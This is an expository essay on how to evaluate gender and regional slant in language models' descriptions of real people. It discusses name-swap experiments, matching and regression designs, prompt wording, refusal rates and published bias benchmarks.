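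Developers also publish system cards, which report a model's test results at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates it slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. The card's summary of safeguard results gives no separate score for how the model describes named people by gender or region. A 99 per cent score for political even-handedness cannot replace that measure, because a model could describe Reske and Tolk differently even if they belonged to the same party.

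US federal purchasing rules also focus on politics. Under an executive order of July 2025, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In guidance that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts. A supplier could satisfy both principles without comparing profiles of women and men.

For now, most of these results come from the companies that make the models. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI systems affect politics. It would make sense to include slant in profiles, since a new model can change it without anyone noticing.

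### Stories and conflicts, where the bias often runs the other way

Recent tests with invented characters show that an evaluation should not assume models disfavour women, even though older studies often found that human writers did.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The prompt didn't specify the character's gender, so the researchers inferred it from the name the model chose. Women were the main characters in at least 80 per cent of stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share for only 5. GPT-2 XL, which predates the training that makes models helpful and inoffensive, made 82 per cent of its characters men. The researchers suspect that this later training caused the shift, although the models differ in many other ways.

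Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female in the models' stories. The rankings were closer to people's stereotypes than to actual employment figures, though for some models, including GPT-4o, only slightly. A model can therefore favour women on average and still follow stereotypes in which occupations it assigns to them. Similarly, profiles could give women more praise overall but less of it for ability. This test can't detect that because it counts who appears in a story but doesn't measure how the story describes them.

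*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang et al., 2026) does examine wording. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 conflicts in which the user describes their own bad behaviour and asks for advice. In one, a beekeeper has spent money meant for the bees' winter sugar on a market stand. Each conflict has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". An LLM judge counts condemning and sympathetic words in the answer and rates its severity, its empathy and how fully it blames the user. Slant is the average difference between the scores of answers to the two versions.

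All ten models were harsher on men in conflicts between partners. On average, answers to men contained 3.3 more condemning words and blamed them entirely 23 percentage points more often. The finding doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge, since a second one agreed on the direction of 97.5 per cent of the gaps. Three people comparing 200 pairs of answers without knowing the user's gender also mostly agreed with the judge.

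The size of the gap is harder to interpret. In the stories about couples, changing the man to a woman also changed his girlfriend to a boyfriend, so the gap may reflect favorable treatment of the girlfriend as much as harsh treatment of the man. In public disputes, where the other party had no stated gender, the average gap in full blame fell to 6 points, and GPT-5.4's gap fell from 22 points to under 3. The gap in severity ratings nearly disappeared.

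*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) reports on a later preprint that varied the gender of the person asking and the gender of the other party separately, using 11,270 disputes from Reddit and four models. The odds that a model blamed the person asking fell by 9 to 52 per cent when that person was a woman, and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 when the other party was a woman. If that holds up, most of the effect comes from the other person in the story. Profiles also mention other people, such as spouses, rivals and predecessors, and a name swap that changes two people at once would not show which change caused a difference in the text.

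GAMA-Bench covers anonymous users who have done something wrong, so its results can't predict how a model would describe a finance minister's successes, but they are more relevant to failures. A model that is harsher on men's misconduct might use the blunt verb when Tolk withdraws the fuel tax and the gentle one when Reske does, which is the reverse of the wording in the invented profiles. An evaluator should therefore test for differences in both directions and score achievements separately from setbacks.

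A review of medical language models found bias in 15 of 16 studies, but that count doesn't show which way the bias runs or how common it is. The 15 studies could report bias in different directions and of very different sizes. The count may also be high partly because studies that find bias are easier to publish than studies that find nothing.

### Short tests and realistic writing

Many bias tests are short and artificial because that makes them easy to run and score. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checked whether these tests predict bias in longer, more realistic text. One test asked the model who "he" was in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and compared the model's confidence with its confidence when the sentence said "she". Two others had the model continue phrases such as "accountant is" and compared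 the probabilities of male and female words.

The realistic tasks were bedtime stories, short portraits of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English. For each occupation, the researchers counted how often the main character was a man or a woman, then calculated the same three measures of bias.

The middle-sized of three Llama 2 models was the least biased on all three short tests. The realistic tasks gave nine results, one for each combination of task and measure, and that model was the least biased in two of them. A model picked at random would be the least biased in about three. The pattern was similar for four Google models. Nine results from three models are too few to rule out a modest link, and all the models are now old, but the study gives no reason to trust a short test as a substitute for realistic tasks.

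Results also differed among the realistic tasks. A model that was fair in bedtime stories was not reliably fair in the language exercises, so realism alone isn't enough. It is safest to test the kind of text the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, and to treat profiles, letters and summaries as separate cases. Lum and colleagues single out a study of model-written recommendation letters as the closest to their ideal.

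Usage data can help in choosing test requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that only about 0.01 per cent of US conversations asked whom or what to vote for. Users more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Ordinary questions about named candidates are therefore at least as realistic a test as a request for a full biography, and they don't require tricking the model into revealing a preference.

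### Adapting what exists

An existing benchmark is enough if it measures what the evaluator wants to measure. Otherwise, parts of it can often be reused. Two newer benchmarks deal more directly with wording. LABE scores agentic and communal language, and FIFO checks for framing in news summaries.

| Question | Test that addresses it | Changes needed for profiles of real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
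| Does the text raise or lower readers' opinion of someone? | Regard, from Sheng and colleagues | Score warmth and competence separately, and check the classifier on whole profiles |
| Does the model widen a gap that human writing already has? | BOLD, from Dhamala and colleagues | Match people on career and prominence, request full profiles, and add politicians from several regions |
| Does the user's name change the answer? | The name test from Eloundou and colleagues | Keep the user the same and swap the name of the person described |
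| Does the model help both political sides equally? | Anthropic's paired requests | Pair people from the same party who differ in gender or region |
| Does the model judge the same misconduct alike? | GAMA-Bench, from Si and colleagues | Put an identical setback in each dossier, and change only one person's gender at a time |

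## Choosing whom to compare with whom

Angela Merkel trained as a physicist in East Germany and led the German government from 2005 to 2021. To learn whether her gender affects how a model describes her, an evaluator would need the model's profile of a man with exactly the same career, and no such man exists. He is hard even to imagine, because Merkel's first cabinet post, in 1991, was minister for women and youth, a job Helmut Kohl would probably not have given to a male physicist new to politics. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a change is the difference between two outcomes for the same person, and we can observe only one of them.

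To try to get around the problem, researchers can swap the name on a single dossier, compare matched real people, or run a regression on everyone. The regression estimates the gap that would remain between a woman and a man with the same measured attributes, such as years in office. The name swap gives the clearest evidence of cause, but the people in it are no longer quite real. The other two designs keep the real people but cannot rule out that an unmeasured difference between them explains the gap.

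### Name swaps in recommendation letters

The best-known name swap is in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first used requests that contained almost no information. ChatGPT wrote 120 letters for a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph, covering five ages and twelve occupations. The odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high in Joseph's letters as in Kelly's, and the odds of a communal word were 0.91 times as high. The odds hardly differed for ability, standout and leadership words (ratios of 1.06 to 1.08). The study reports no significance tests for these ratios. Because every woman was called Kelly and every man Joseph, the differences could come from the two names rather than from gender.

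For the main experiment, Wan and colleagues built dossiers from Wikipedia biographies of actors, comedians, writers, chefs and others. They picked two paragraphs at random from each biography and made a male and a female version, with new names and matching pronouns. ChatGPT wrote a letter for each of the 6,028 resulting dossiers, half male and half female, and Alpaca, a small open model, produced 4,228 usable letters. Software labelled each sentence in the letters as formal or not, positive or not, and agentic or communal. The study then compared the average share of sentences with each label between letters for men and letters for women.

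| Share of sentences | ChatGPT, test statistic | ChatGPT, approximate effect size | Alpaca, test statistic | Alpaca, approximate effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Positive | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Agentic | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |

All the gaps favour men. The paper gives only the test statistics, which grow with the number of letters, so a small gap can look large in a sample of 6,000. The effect sizes here express each gap as a fraction of the standard deviation, the typical spread among letters. Each is the test statistic multiplied by √(2/n), where n is the number of letters per gender. This assumes equal groups, which is safe for ChatGPT but a guess for Alpaca. An effect size of 0.27 is modest. It means that a randomly chosen man's letter would have a higher share of agentic sentences than a randomly chosen woman's about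 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

The test also treated the letters as independent, although each biography had produced both a man's letter and a woman's. A letter for a chef differs from a letter for a comedian whatever the person's gender, and an unpaired test counts that variation as noise. Comparing the two letters from each biography removes that variation. The published statistic therefore probably understates the strength of the evidence for a gap in agency, although pairing the letters does not change the size of the gap.

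Wan and colleagues then used a second program to find the sentences in each letter that the biography didn't support, and compared them with the whole letter. Compared with ChatGPT's full letters, the unsupported sentences were more formal and more positive in letters for men, and less agentic in letters for women. Wan and colleagues conclude that models amplify gender bias when they invent things.

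I don't think the numbers support that conclusion.

The tests were one-sided and checked only whether unsupported sentences scored higher for men and lower for women. Where they did not, the reported p-value was 0.99 or 1.00, which means the difference clearly ran the other way. In ChatGPT's letters, unsupported sentences must therefore have been more formal and more positive for women as well as men, and less agentic for men as well as women. For both models and all three measures, the shift went in the same direction for both sexes. Evidence of amplification would have to show a wider gap between men and women in unsupported sentences than in supported ones.

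Kaplan used no dossiers and many more names: the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote one letter per name for each of six requests. Communal words, or words that letter-writing guides advise against, were more common for female names on four of the six. Female names got less agentic language in letters for "an early career award" and "a kind colleague award", but more when the request named a longer, more specific version of each award. So a swap that uses a single request may find a gap that runs the other way for other requests.

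Comparing a single pair of names is just as risky. Kaplan also collected 100 letters each for Mary and James, using the early career request. Mary's letters contained more agentic language than James's, although on the same request, letters for the 100 female names had contained less of it than letters for the male names.

### Newer models

In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025. They wrote 30 descriptions of applicants for surgical training and used each twice, once with the name Hannah and once with the name Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11 per cent of Hannah's letters and 2.15 per cent of Eric's, and communal words made up 0.86 and 0.88 per cent respectively. Hannah's letters had more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication.

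Those three differences are probably chance, since the study compared 30 measures, not counting the gendered words, which had to differ. In a second run, the applicant was always called Alex and only the pronouns changed. None of the three differences recurred, but a new one appeared in words about helping others. With 30 pairs, however, the study could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.53 or more. The gap in agency in Wan's letters was half that size, so the study could easily have missed a similar one.

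*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using four student biographies, each in a male and a female version, and 100 names per gender. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, wrote 800 career plans under each of two instructions. The first was to rely on the student's experience and skills and avoid gender stereotypes. The second was to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs.

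| Share of agentic sentences | Men | Women | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to avoid stereotypes | 61.0% | 59.1% | 0.12 |
| Instruction to follow stereotypes | 63.1% | 28.8% | 1.90 |

The gap under the neutral instruction could be chance. The biased instruction is a useful control because it shows that the method detects deliberate slant. Nearly all of that slant came from the texts about women, which a score for the difference alone would not show. The neutral instruction told the model to avoid stereotypes, which ordinary users don't do, so everyday use may produce more slant than the neutral result suggests. Students who wrote the same kind of plan without AI produced a gap of 12 points, but with only 20 essays per gender.

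Two other studies bear on what a swap should measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 newer models the letter requests that contain almost no information, along with a questionnaire about sexism. Models with more sexist answers did not write more gendered letters. If anything, they wrote less gendered ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran paired résumés through more than a dozen models. GPT-3.5 Turbo called back White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants with the same résumé, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. Large paired samples can thus detect very small gaps, although this gap was in decisions rather than wording.

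### What else a name changes

Changing a famous person's name does not hide who they are, because the other biographical details still identify them. One of ChatGPT's letters in the study by Wan and colleagues recommends "Kiril Renner", an actress who starred in Truffaut's *The Story of Adèle H.* at 19, won five César awards and recorded an album with Serge Gainsbourg. Anyone who follows French cinema will recognise Isabelle Adjani. An Alpaca letter recommends the actor "Christoph Walters" for playing Shug Walters in *The Color Purple*. Margaret Avery played that role, a woman called Shug Avery, and the software had replaced the surname of both the actress and her character.

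A dossier about "Andreas Merkel", German chancellor from 2005 to 2021, would have the same problem. The model might draw on everything it has read about Angela Merkel, correct the name, or treat the request as fiction. Removing the chancellorship would solve this, but the text would then no longer be about Merkel's career in any useful sense. Researchers can check for this problem by giving the model the dossier without a name and asking who it describes. If the model can identify the person, the dossier should go into a matched comparison instead. The remaining dossiers will mostly be about little-known people, so we can't learn much about famous people from a clean swap.

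Even an unknown person's name suggests more than gender. "Mary" suggests an older American than "Madison" does, and other names suggest a social class, an ethnic group or a country. If the women's names in a test sound older than the men's, a gap between the two groups may reflect age. Kaplan's list also leaves out most names that are common outside the United States. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) swapped the names of scientific authors to see whose papers models would select. It notes that institution, cultural background and subfield can interact with gender outside the experiment.

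The remedy is to use dozens of names per group, balanced for birth decade and background. Texts that share a name are not independent, so adding texts per name is a poor substitute for adding names. Keeping a neutral name and changing the pronouns, as Mao does with "Alex", is a good second test because it removes the other associations, but it also gives the model a weaker signal of gender.

### Matching real people

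For well-known people, the evaluator has to find counterparts. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) did this for 444,045 English Wikipedia articles about living people. Comparing all the women with all the men mostly reveals a difference in occupation. The words most typical of men's articles included "season", "League" and "club" because more of the men played sport, not because editors left out women's sporting careers.

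Field and colleagues therefore matched each woman with the most similar man, using the categories that editors attach to articles. They gave more weight to rare shared categories, such as "American short story writers", than to common ones, such as "Living people". They also corrected for the number of categories on each article, since otherwise the method would favour either long, well-maintained articles or very thin ones. They dropped any pair with fewer than two categories in common. After matching, gendered words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced the sports terms at the top of the list.

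Matching also changed conclusions about article length. The researchers compared articles about three groups of Americans with articles about other, mostly white Americans whose categories mention no ethnicity.

| Average words per article | Before matching: group | Before matching: others | After matching: group | After matching: counterparts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African American | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
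| Asian American | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

All three groups appear to get longer articles before matching. After matching, two of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and the difference for Asian Americans reverses. Women's articles were shorter than those of matched men (669 words against 792), whereas earlier studies had found them longer. Matching may explain this discrepancy, but Field and colleagues also excluded very short articles and people who had died, which could have contributed.

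Matching reduced the sample from about 109,000 women with articles to about 65,000, so the result doesn't cover the other 40 per cent. People with no counterpart, such as Merkel, are often the most unusual. Matching on Wikipedia's categories also cannot reveal bias in the categories themselves.

The direction of a measured gap can depend on the comparison group, so reporting only one comparison would give an incomplete result. Articles about African American women were available in fewer languages than articles about comparable American women with no ethnic category, but in more languages than articles about comparable American men with no ethnic category.

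Field and colleagues also tested their method on groups where it should find no difference. They matched random sets of articles, and sets that shared an arbitrary category, such as American football players from Pennsylvania, and checked that the matched groups looked alike. An evaluator can run a similar check with little effort by splitting the male ministers at random and comparing the halves. If the procedure regularly finds slant between them, something is wrong with the matching or the test.

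### Ministers and scientists

Anders Borg and Magdalena Andersson make a good pair because both were economists who ran Sweden's finance ministry for a long time, he from 2006 to 2014 and she from 2014 to 2021. But they belonged to opposing parties, and he faced the financial crisis while she faced the pandemic. She also later became prime minister, which any general profile would put first. Asking only about each person's time as finance minister removes that last difference. The other differences have to balance out over many pairs, including some in which the woman belongs to the conservative party.

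The scientists May-Britt and Edvard Moser are about as closely matched as two real people can be. Both finished their doctorates in Oslo in 1995, and they shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in medicine for their joint work on the brain's navigation system. Such pairs are far too rare to fill a sample, so for everyone else the evaluator needs a list of matching variables, fixed before the model writes anything.

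| What to hold equal | Finance ministers | Scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job | Finance portfolio, with a seat in cabinet | Subfield, such as neurophysiology rather than biology |
| Period | Took office within about three years of each other | Doctorates within about three years of each other |
| Setting | System of government, size and wealth of the country | Country and type of institution |
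| Background | Economist, lawyer or career politician | Doctoral university and early research posts |
| Record | Length of service, economic conditions, reason for leaving | Main findings, prizes and publications |
| Prominence | News mentions before a fixed date | News mentions before a fixed date |

Each extra matching variable makes the pairs more alike but leaves fewer of them. An evaluator can reasonably require an exact match on job and a near match on period, and accept looser matches on the rest. The evaluator should then check that the groups have similar averages on every variable. A common rule of thumb is that the averages should differ by no more than 0.1 standard deviations.

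### How matching on rank can hide earlier discrimination

Rank and citations are easy to find, but both may already reflect how people treated the scientist. Suppose 100 women and 100 men do equally good work, and universities promote 50 of the men and 30 of the women to full professor. Suppose a model then calls 30 per cent of the full professors "brilliant" and 10 per cent of everyone else, whatever their gender. It will use the word for 20 of the men and 16 of the women. An evaluator who matches on the quality of the work will find this gap of four, but one who matches on rank will find no gap.

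Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The model treats women and men of the same rank alike, while the comparison that leaves rank out shows that it passes on an earlier injustice. It is best to report both comparisons, one that matches people only on facts from the start of their careers and one that also matches them on rank and citations.

Matching on rank can also make a slanted model look fair. If women need stronger work than men to become professors, female professors will on average be better scientists than their male counterparts, and a model that praises both equally will understate the women's work. Field and colleagues found a pattern on Wikipedia that is consistent with this kind of selection. African Americans were slightly less likely than their counterparts to have an article in German, and among pairs where both had one, the African Americans had longer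 English articles (1,406 words against 1,291). One possible explanation is that African Americans had to be more notable to get a German article.

Citations may be skewed in the same way. In *Who Gets Cited?*, GPT-4o favoured papers by men even when men were not the majority of the candidates. The other models mostly favoured whichever gender was more common, which also favours men in a male-dominated field. If people increasingly let models choose their references, citation counts will become a worse measure of merit.

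### Regression

A regression keeps the people whom matching discards. For a set of ministers, it might take this form:

score = a + b × woman + c × years in office + d × prominence + error

Here "score" is a measure of the text, such as the share of agentic sentences, and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The coefficient b estimates the gap in score between a woman and a man with equal years in office and equal prominence. The method doesn't require finding a close counterpart for each person, and it can include many more attributes than these two.

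Regression can hide gaps in the data. If nearly all the ministers who served more than ten years are men, it estimates the score for long-serving women by extending a line past the data. Matching would make that gap obvious. Regression also requires the evaluator to list every attribute that matters and assume how each relates to the score, for example that the tenth year in office counts as much as the second. A sensible compromise is to match first and then use regression to adjust for the differences that remain within pairs.

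The attributes must come from a source other than the text under test. If an evaluator uses the model's own profile to decide whether a minister is "controversial", and then adjusts for controversy, the adjustment removes part of the slant being measured. A similar problem arose in a case about traffic stops in North Carolina, where a judge rejected a statistical analysis partly because it did not adjust for how drivers behaved towards the police. But an officer's treatment of a driver may affect both how the driver behaves and how the officer records it. Electoral records, budgets and dates of appointment are safer. Press reputation is risky because news coverage may already contain the same slant. Comparing the model's text with a reference text helps to separate the press's slant from the model's.

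### Why region is harder than gender

Women and men hold the same offices in the same countries, so an evaluator can find a male and a female finance minister who worked under the same constitution, press and economy. Ministers from different regions never share all of these. A deficit of 3 per cent is unremarkable in one country but a major achievement in another that has just defaulted on its debts. One minister may have had to win over a parliament, while another served a president who faced no real opposition. If a model credits the first minister with more skill in negotiation, the difference may be accurate.

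Swapping names doesn't isolate the effect of region. Changing Hanna Reske's name to Ama Mensah while leaving her in the same European country tests how the model treats a European minister with a Ghanaian name. Moving her to Ghana also changes what her record means. Both tests are worth running as long as nobody mistakes the result for the effect of region alone.

Matching can narrow the gap somewhat. Ministers from countries with similar incomes, systems of government and press freedom make better pairs than ministers matched only by office, and comparing several countries per region reduces the influence of any one. Language also complicates the comparison. Field and colleagues found that a person's biography was more likely to exist in languages connected with that person's background, so the material available to a model varies with the subject and the language. They also cite research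 on members of the European Parliament in which nationality and year of birth seemed to affect the results more than gender did. A test for gender slant should therefore compare women and men within each country before pooling the countries.

### Is gender something one can switch?

Some scholars object to the idea of changing a person's social category while holding everything else fixed. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes this argument about race and says it applies to sex with some changes. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and gets a newspaper for free. Kohler-Hausmann argues that a white Eddie Murphy would differ from the real one in more than race. Living as a Black man in America shaped his schooling, speech and humour, so changing his race would mean changing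 his past as well. She compares isolating the effect of his race to asking for the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay with history, language and institutions held equal, which would leave nothing to compare.

The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin shift attention from the person being judged to the decision-maker, and ask what happens when the decision-maker perceives a different race or gender. The evaluator can then change a cue and observe the response, without having to imagine Angela Merkel as a man.

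This reply works better for a language model than for an employer. An evaluator can give the same model a résumé under two different names in separate conversations, hundreds of times each, but an employer who has read it under one name cannot read it afresh under the other. The evaluator can therefore observe both outcomes when the question is only how the model responds to a cue.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the cue also changes what the other facts mean. In her example, a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for a job wearing identical skirts, but they are not identical candidates because a skirt means something different on each of them. Similarly, the dossier entry "has two small children" may suggest a divided life in a profile of Reske and a rounded one in a profile of Tolk. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) return to the question of whether the effect of perceived race is the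 same thing as discrimination.

She still thinks such experiments provide good evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that candidates with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. She regards that agreement as a moral judgement, which no statistical method can supply. Evaluators should make such judgements openly. If they think a finance minister's children have no place in an account of the budget, they should write that in the evaluation plan and fail the model when it mentions the children more often for one sex than the other. A swap can support the claim that the model used less agentic language when this dossier carried a woman's name, but not the claim that it would have described Merkel differently if she were a man.

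## Getting the texts: people, prompts, languages and refusals

An evaluator needs a pool of people before matching them, and three public sources can supply one. Pantheon is a dataset of about 89,000 famous people from every field, drawn from Wikipedia. WhoGov lists the cabinet members of most countries for each year since 1966, with their gender, party and portfolio. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, covers far more people than either. Anyone can query it for a list such as every finance minister since 2000, but volunteers fill it in, and it has more gaps for small countries.

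### How a fame threshold skews the list

The largest study of how models describe political figures started from Pantheon. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, kept people born after 1850 who were still alive or had died after 1920. Each also needed a full name and a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The researchers then gave each person a popularity score:

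score = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

L is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV measures how much the views fluctuate over time. Politicians and military figures needed a score of about 13, economists and judges needed 15, and people in most other occupations needed 16. Activists, diplomats and political scientists had no minimum. With a CV of 1, a minister with 20,000 views and articles in 15 languages would score 12.6 and be left out, but with articles in 30 languages the same minister would score 13.3 and be included. The final list had 3,991 names.

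These rules favour people whom many Wikipedias cover. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that the list has too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) reused the list's 2,371 politicians, military figures, diplomats, activists and political scientists. Only 57 of them, or 2.4 per cent, were born in China, which has about a sixth of the world's population.

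A threshold can reduce the number of women in the same way. Suppose 1,000 male and 1,000 female ministers are considered, and the men are on average half a standard deviation more prominent. A threshold one standard deviation above the men's average would admit about 159 men and 67 women. Raising it to two standard deviations would leave 23 men and 6 women, so a stricter threshold makes the imbalance worse. A list that goes back to 1850 also includes decades when hardly any women held office. Buyl and colleagues do not report results by gender.

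For a comparison of ministers, it is better to select people by office. The evaluator can take every finance minister in WhoGov who took office within a chosen period, then sample equal numbers of women and men within each region. This lets the evaluator match ministers on prominence instead of requiring it for inclusion. However, the sample will include ministers about whom the model has very little information.

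### Checking that the model means the right person

When Buyl and colleagues asked about Dmitry Pavlov, the Chinese model Baichuan described Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist known for his work with dogs. Jamba, an Israeli model, described a boxer born in 1992. Scoring texts about the wrong person would not measure how a model frames the person on the list.

The researchers therefore had GPT-4o compare every description with the person's Wikipedia summary and answer "yes", "no" or "refusal". This check removed 14 per cent of the descriptions, either because they did not match or because the model had declined to answer. Among the larger models that Noels and colleagues kept, 8.8 per cent of descriptions did not match and 3.3 per cent were refusals. The check is deliberately loose: GPT-4o had to judge only whether the two texts "vaguely" refer to the same person, so a profile with the wrong party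 or the wrong years in office can pass.

Asking the model directly about each person can supplement this check. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of Spanish party leaders, sent 20 requests about each name, with five wordings for each of four topics. The topics were whether the model recognised the person, the person's party and role, their left-right position, and their views on issues. Stable answers suggest that the model associates the name with a specific person.

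Adding a short description to the name prevents many mix-ups. When given a request about Michael Collins, Google's Gemini replied that the name belongs to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. "Michael Collins, the Irish revolutionary" would have made clear which one was meant. The evaluator should add the same kind of detail for everyone, since "finance minister" and "controversial finance minister" can lead to different profiles.

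Studies should also report how many texts the check removes from each group. If it removes 5 per cent of profiles of European ministers and 25 per cent of profiles of African ministers, the remaining African ministers will mostly be the famous ones, and the two groups may no longer match.

### What to ask for

Buyl and colleagues used the prompt "Tell me about X", which is close to what an ordinary user might type and gives no hint that anyone will examine the tone. The prompt also lets the model choose and order the facts, but the answer may read more like notes than a profile. Claude's description of Edward Snowden, for example, was mostly bullet points under four headings. Requests for texts that people use at work will produce more continuous prose, and each kind of text has its own conventions.

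| Request | What it is likely to show | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tell me about X" | Which facts the model selects, and in what order | Lists of dates with few trait words |
| A 100-word introduction for X as a conference speaker | The kind and degree of praise | Tone hardly varies because everyone gets praise |
| A briefing for someone about to meet X | Judgements of ability, weaknesses and prospects | More hedging and more refusals |
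| A 300-word newspaper profile of X | The opening, family details and treatment of setbacks | Invented quotations and scenes |

An evaluator should use several of these and report the results for each separately. In Kaplan's study, the slant in ChatGPT's letters changed direction between requests, and averaging over requests could hide such a change.

Each request also needs several wordings. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 newer models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten neutral ones, each from a different prompt. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Differences among the ten neutral passages within a combination made up 88 per cent of the variation. This proportion stayed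 the same when the researchers turned off the models' randomness, so the differences came from the wording of the prompts rather than chance.

In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one side's term for a political issue with the other side's in the prompt reversed open models' positions in 17 per cent of comparisons and closed models' positions in 4 per cent. The user's stated ideology also shifted the models' positions. Prompts about ministers should therefore avoid partisan terms, and the evaluator should run them in a new conversation with no stored information about the user.

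Buyl and colleagues tried different prompts about 200 people and kept the combination that produced the fewest unusable answers. That makes sense for measuring tone, but refusal rates measured with a prompt chosen to avoid refusals will understate how often users get them.

### Repeats, settings and versions

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so repeated requests produce much the same text. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0, a common default, and repeated each request five times. Repeating requests at the default temperature is better for studying what users see, because a word that appears in 30 per cent of profiles at that setting might appear in all or none of them at zero.

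Buyl and colleagues collected only one description per person from each model in each language, which was still enough to estimate averages over thousands of people well. Repeating a prompt makes the estimate for one person more precise, but a group average benefits more from adding people. If texts about the same person vary as much as the averages for different people do, one text on each of 1,000 people estimates the group average with less than half the standard error of ten texts on each of 100 people. But there may be only 60 suitable female finance ministers in the world, and once the evaluator has included them all, the only way to get more data is to repeat the prompts or reword them.

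When web search is on, a profile depends partly on the pages the system finds that day, so a slant may come from the search results. Turning search off shows what the model learned in training. An evaluator interested in users' experience needs both conditions and should save the pages found.

Safety filters also affect refusals. Buyl and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional filters. Noels and colleagues reran the requests on a different Gemini model with Google's default filters on, and got far more refusals.

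The evaluator should record the exact model identifier, because product names are ambiguous. The Oversight Board's report uses "Claude Sonnet 4" for a model whose identifier shows it was version 4.5, from September 2025. The report's appendix gives the model's release date as October 2024. Anyone repeating the study would have to rely on the identifier. The evaluator should also record the date, the full prompt, any standing instructions to the model, the temperature, and the search and filter settings.

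### 3,991 people in six languages

Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They tested each model in whichever of the six languages it supported, which gave 77 combinations of model and language.

The researchers first asked a model to describe a person. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, saying that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model had to choose one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Claude, for example, rated its description of Snowden "neutral". After checks on both stages, 257,417 of the 307,307 responses remained.

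To find patterns, the researchers had GPT-4 tag each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or for nationalisation, using the person's English Wikipedia summary. They then compared the average ratings for each tag.

The prompting language clearly affected how models rated people. In English, French and Spanish, models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and the environment. In Chinese, they favoured people with pro-China positions and rated China's critics very low. In Russian, the ratings were more favourable to supporters of Russia and less favourable to the West, and in Arabic they favoured advocates of free markets.

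Ratings also varied in broadly similar ways with the developer's region. Western models favoured people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries rated the same people relatively low. Russian models favoured pro-Russian figures, and Chinese models rated China's critics especially low. The gap was widest when both language and region differed. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher.

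Models from the same country differed as well. Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people with progressive positions, although both are American.

Buyl and colleagues compared what different models wrote about the same people, whereas a test for framing slant compares what one model writes about different people. The differences they found therefore don't show that any of the models is slanted in the sense used here. They also decline to call any model biased, because they doubt that a neutral standard exists. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*) that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use the models.

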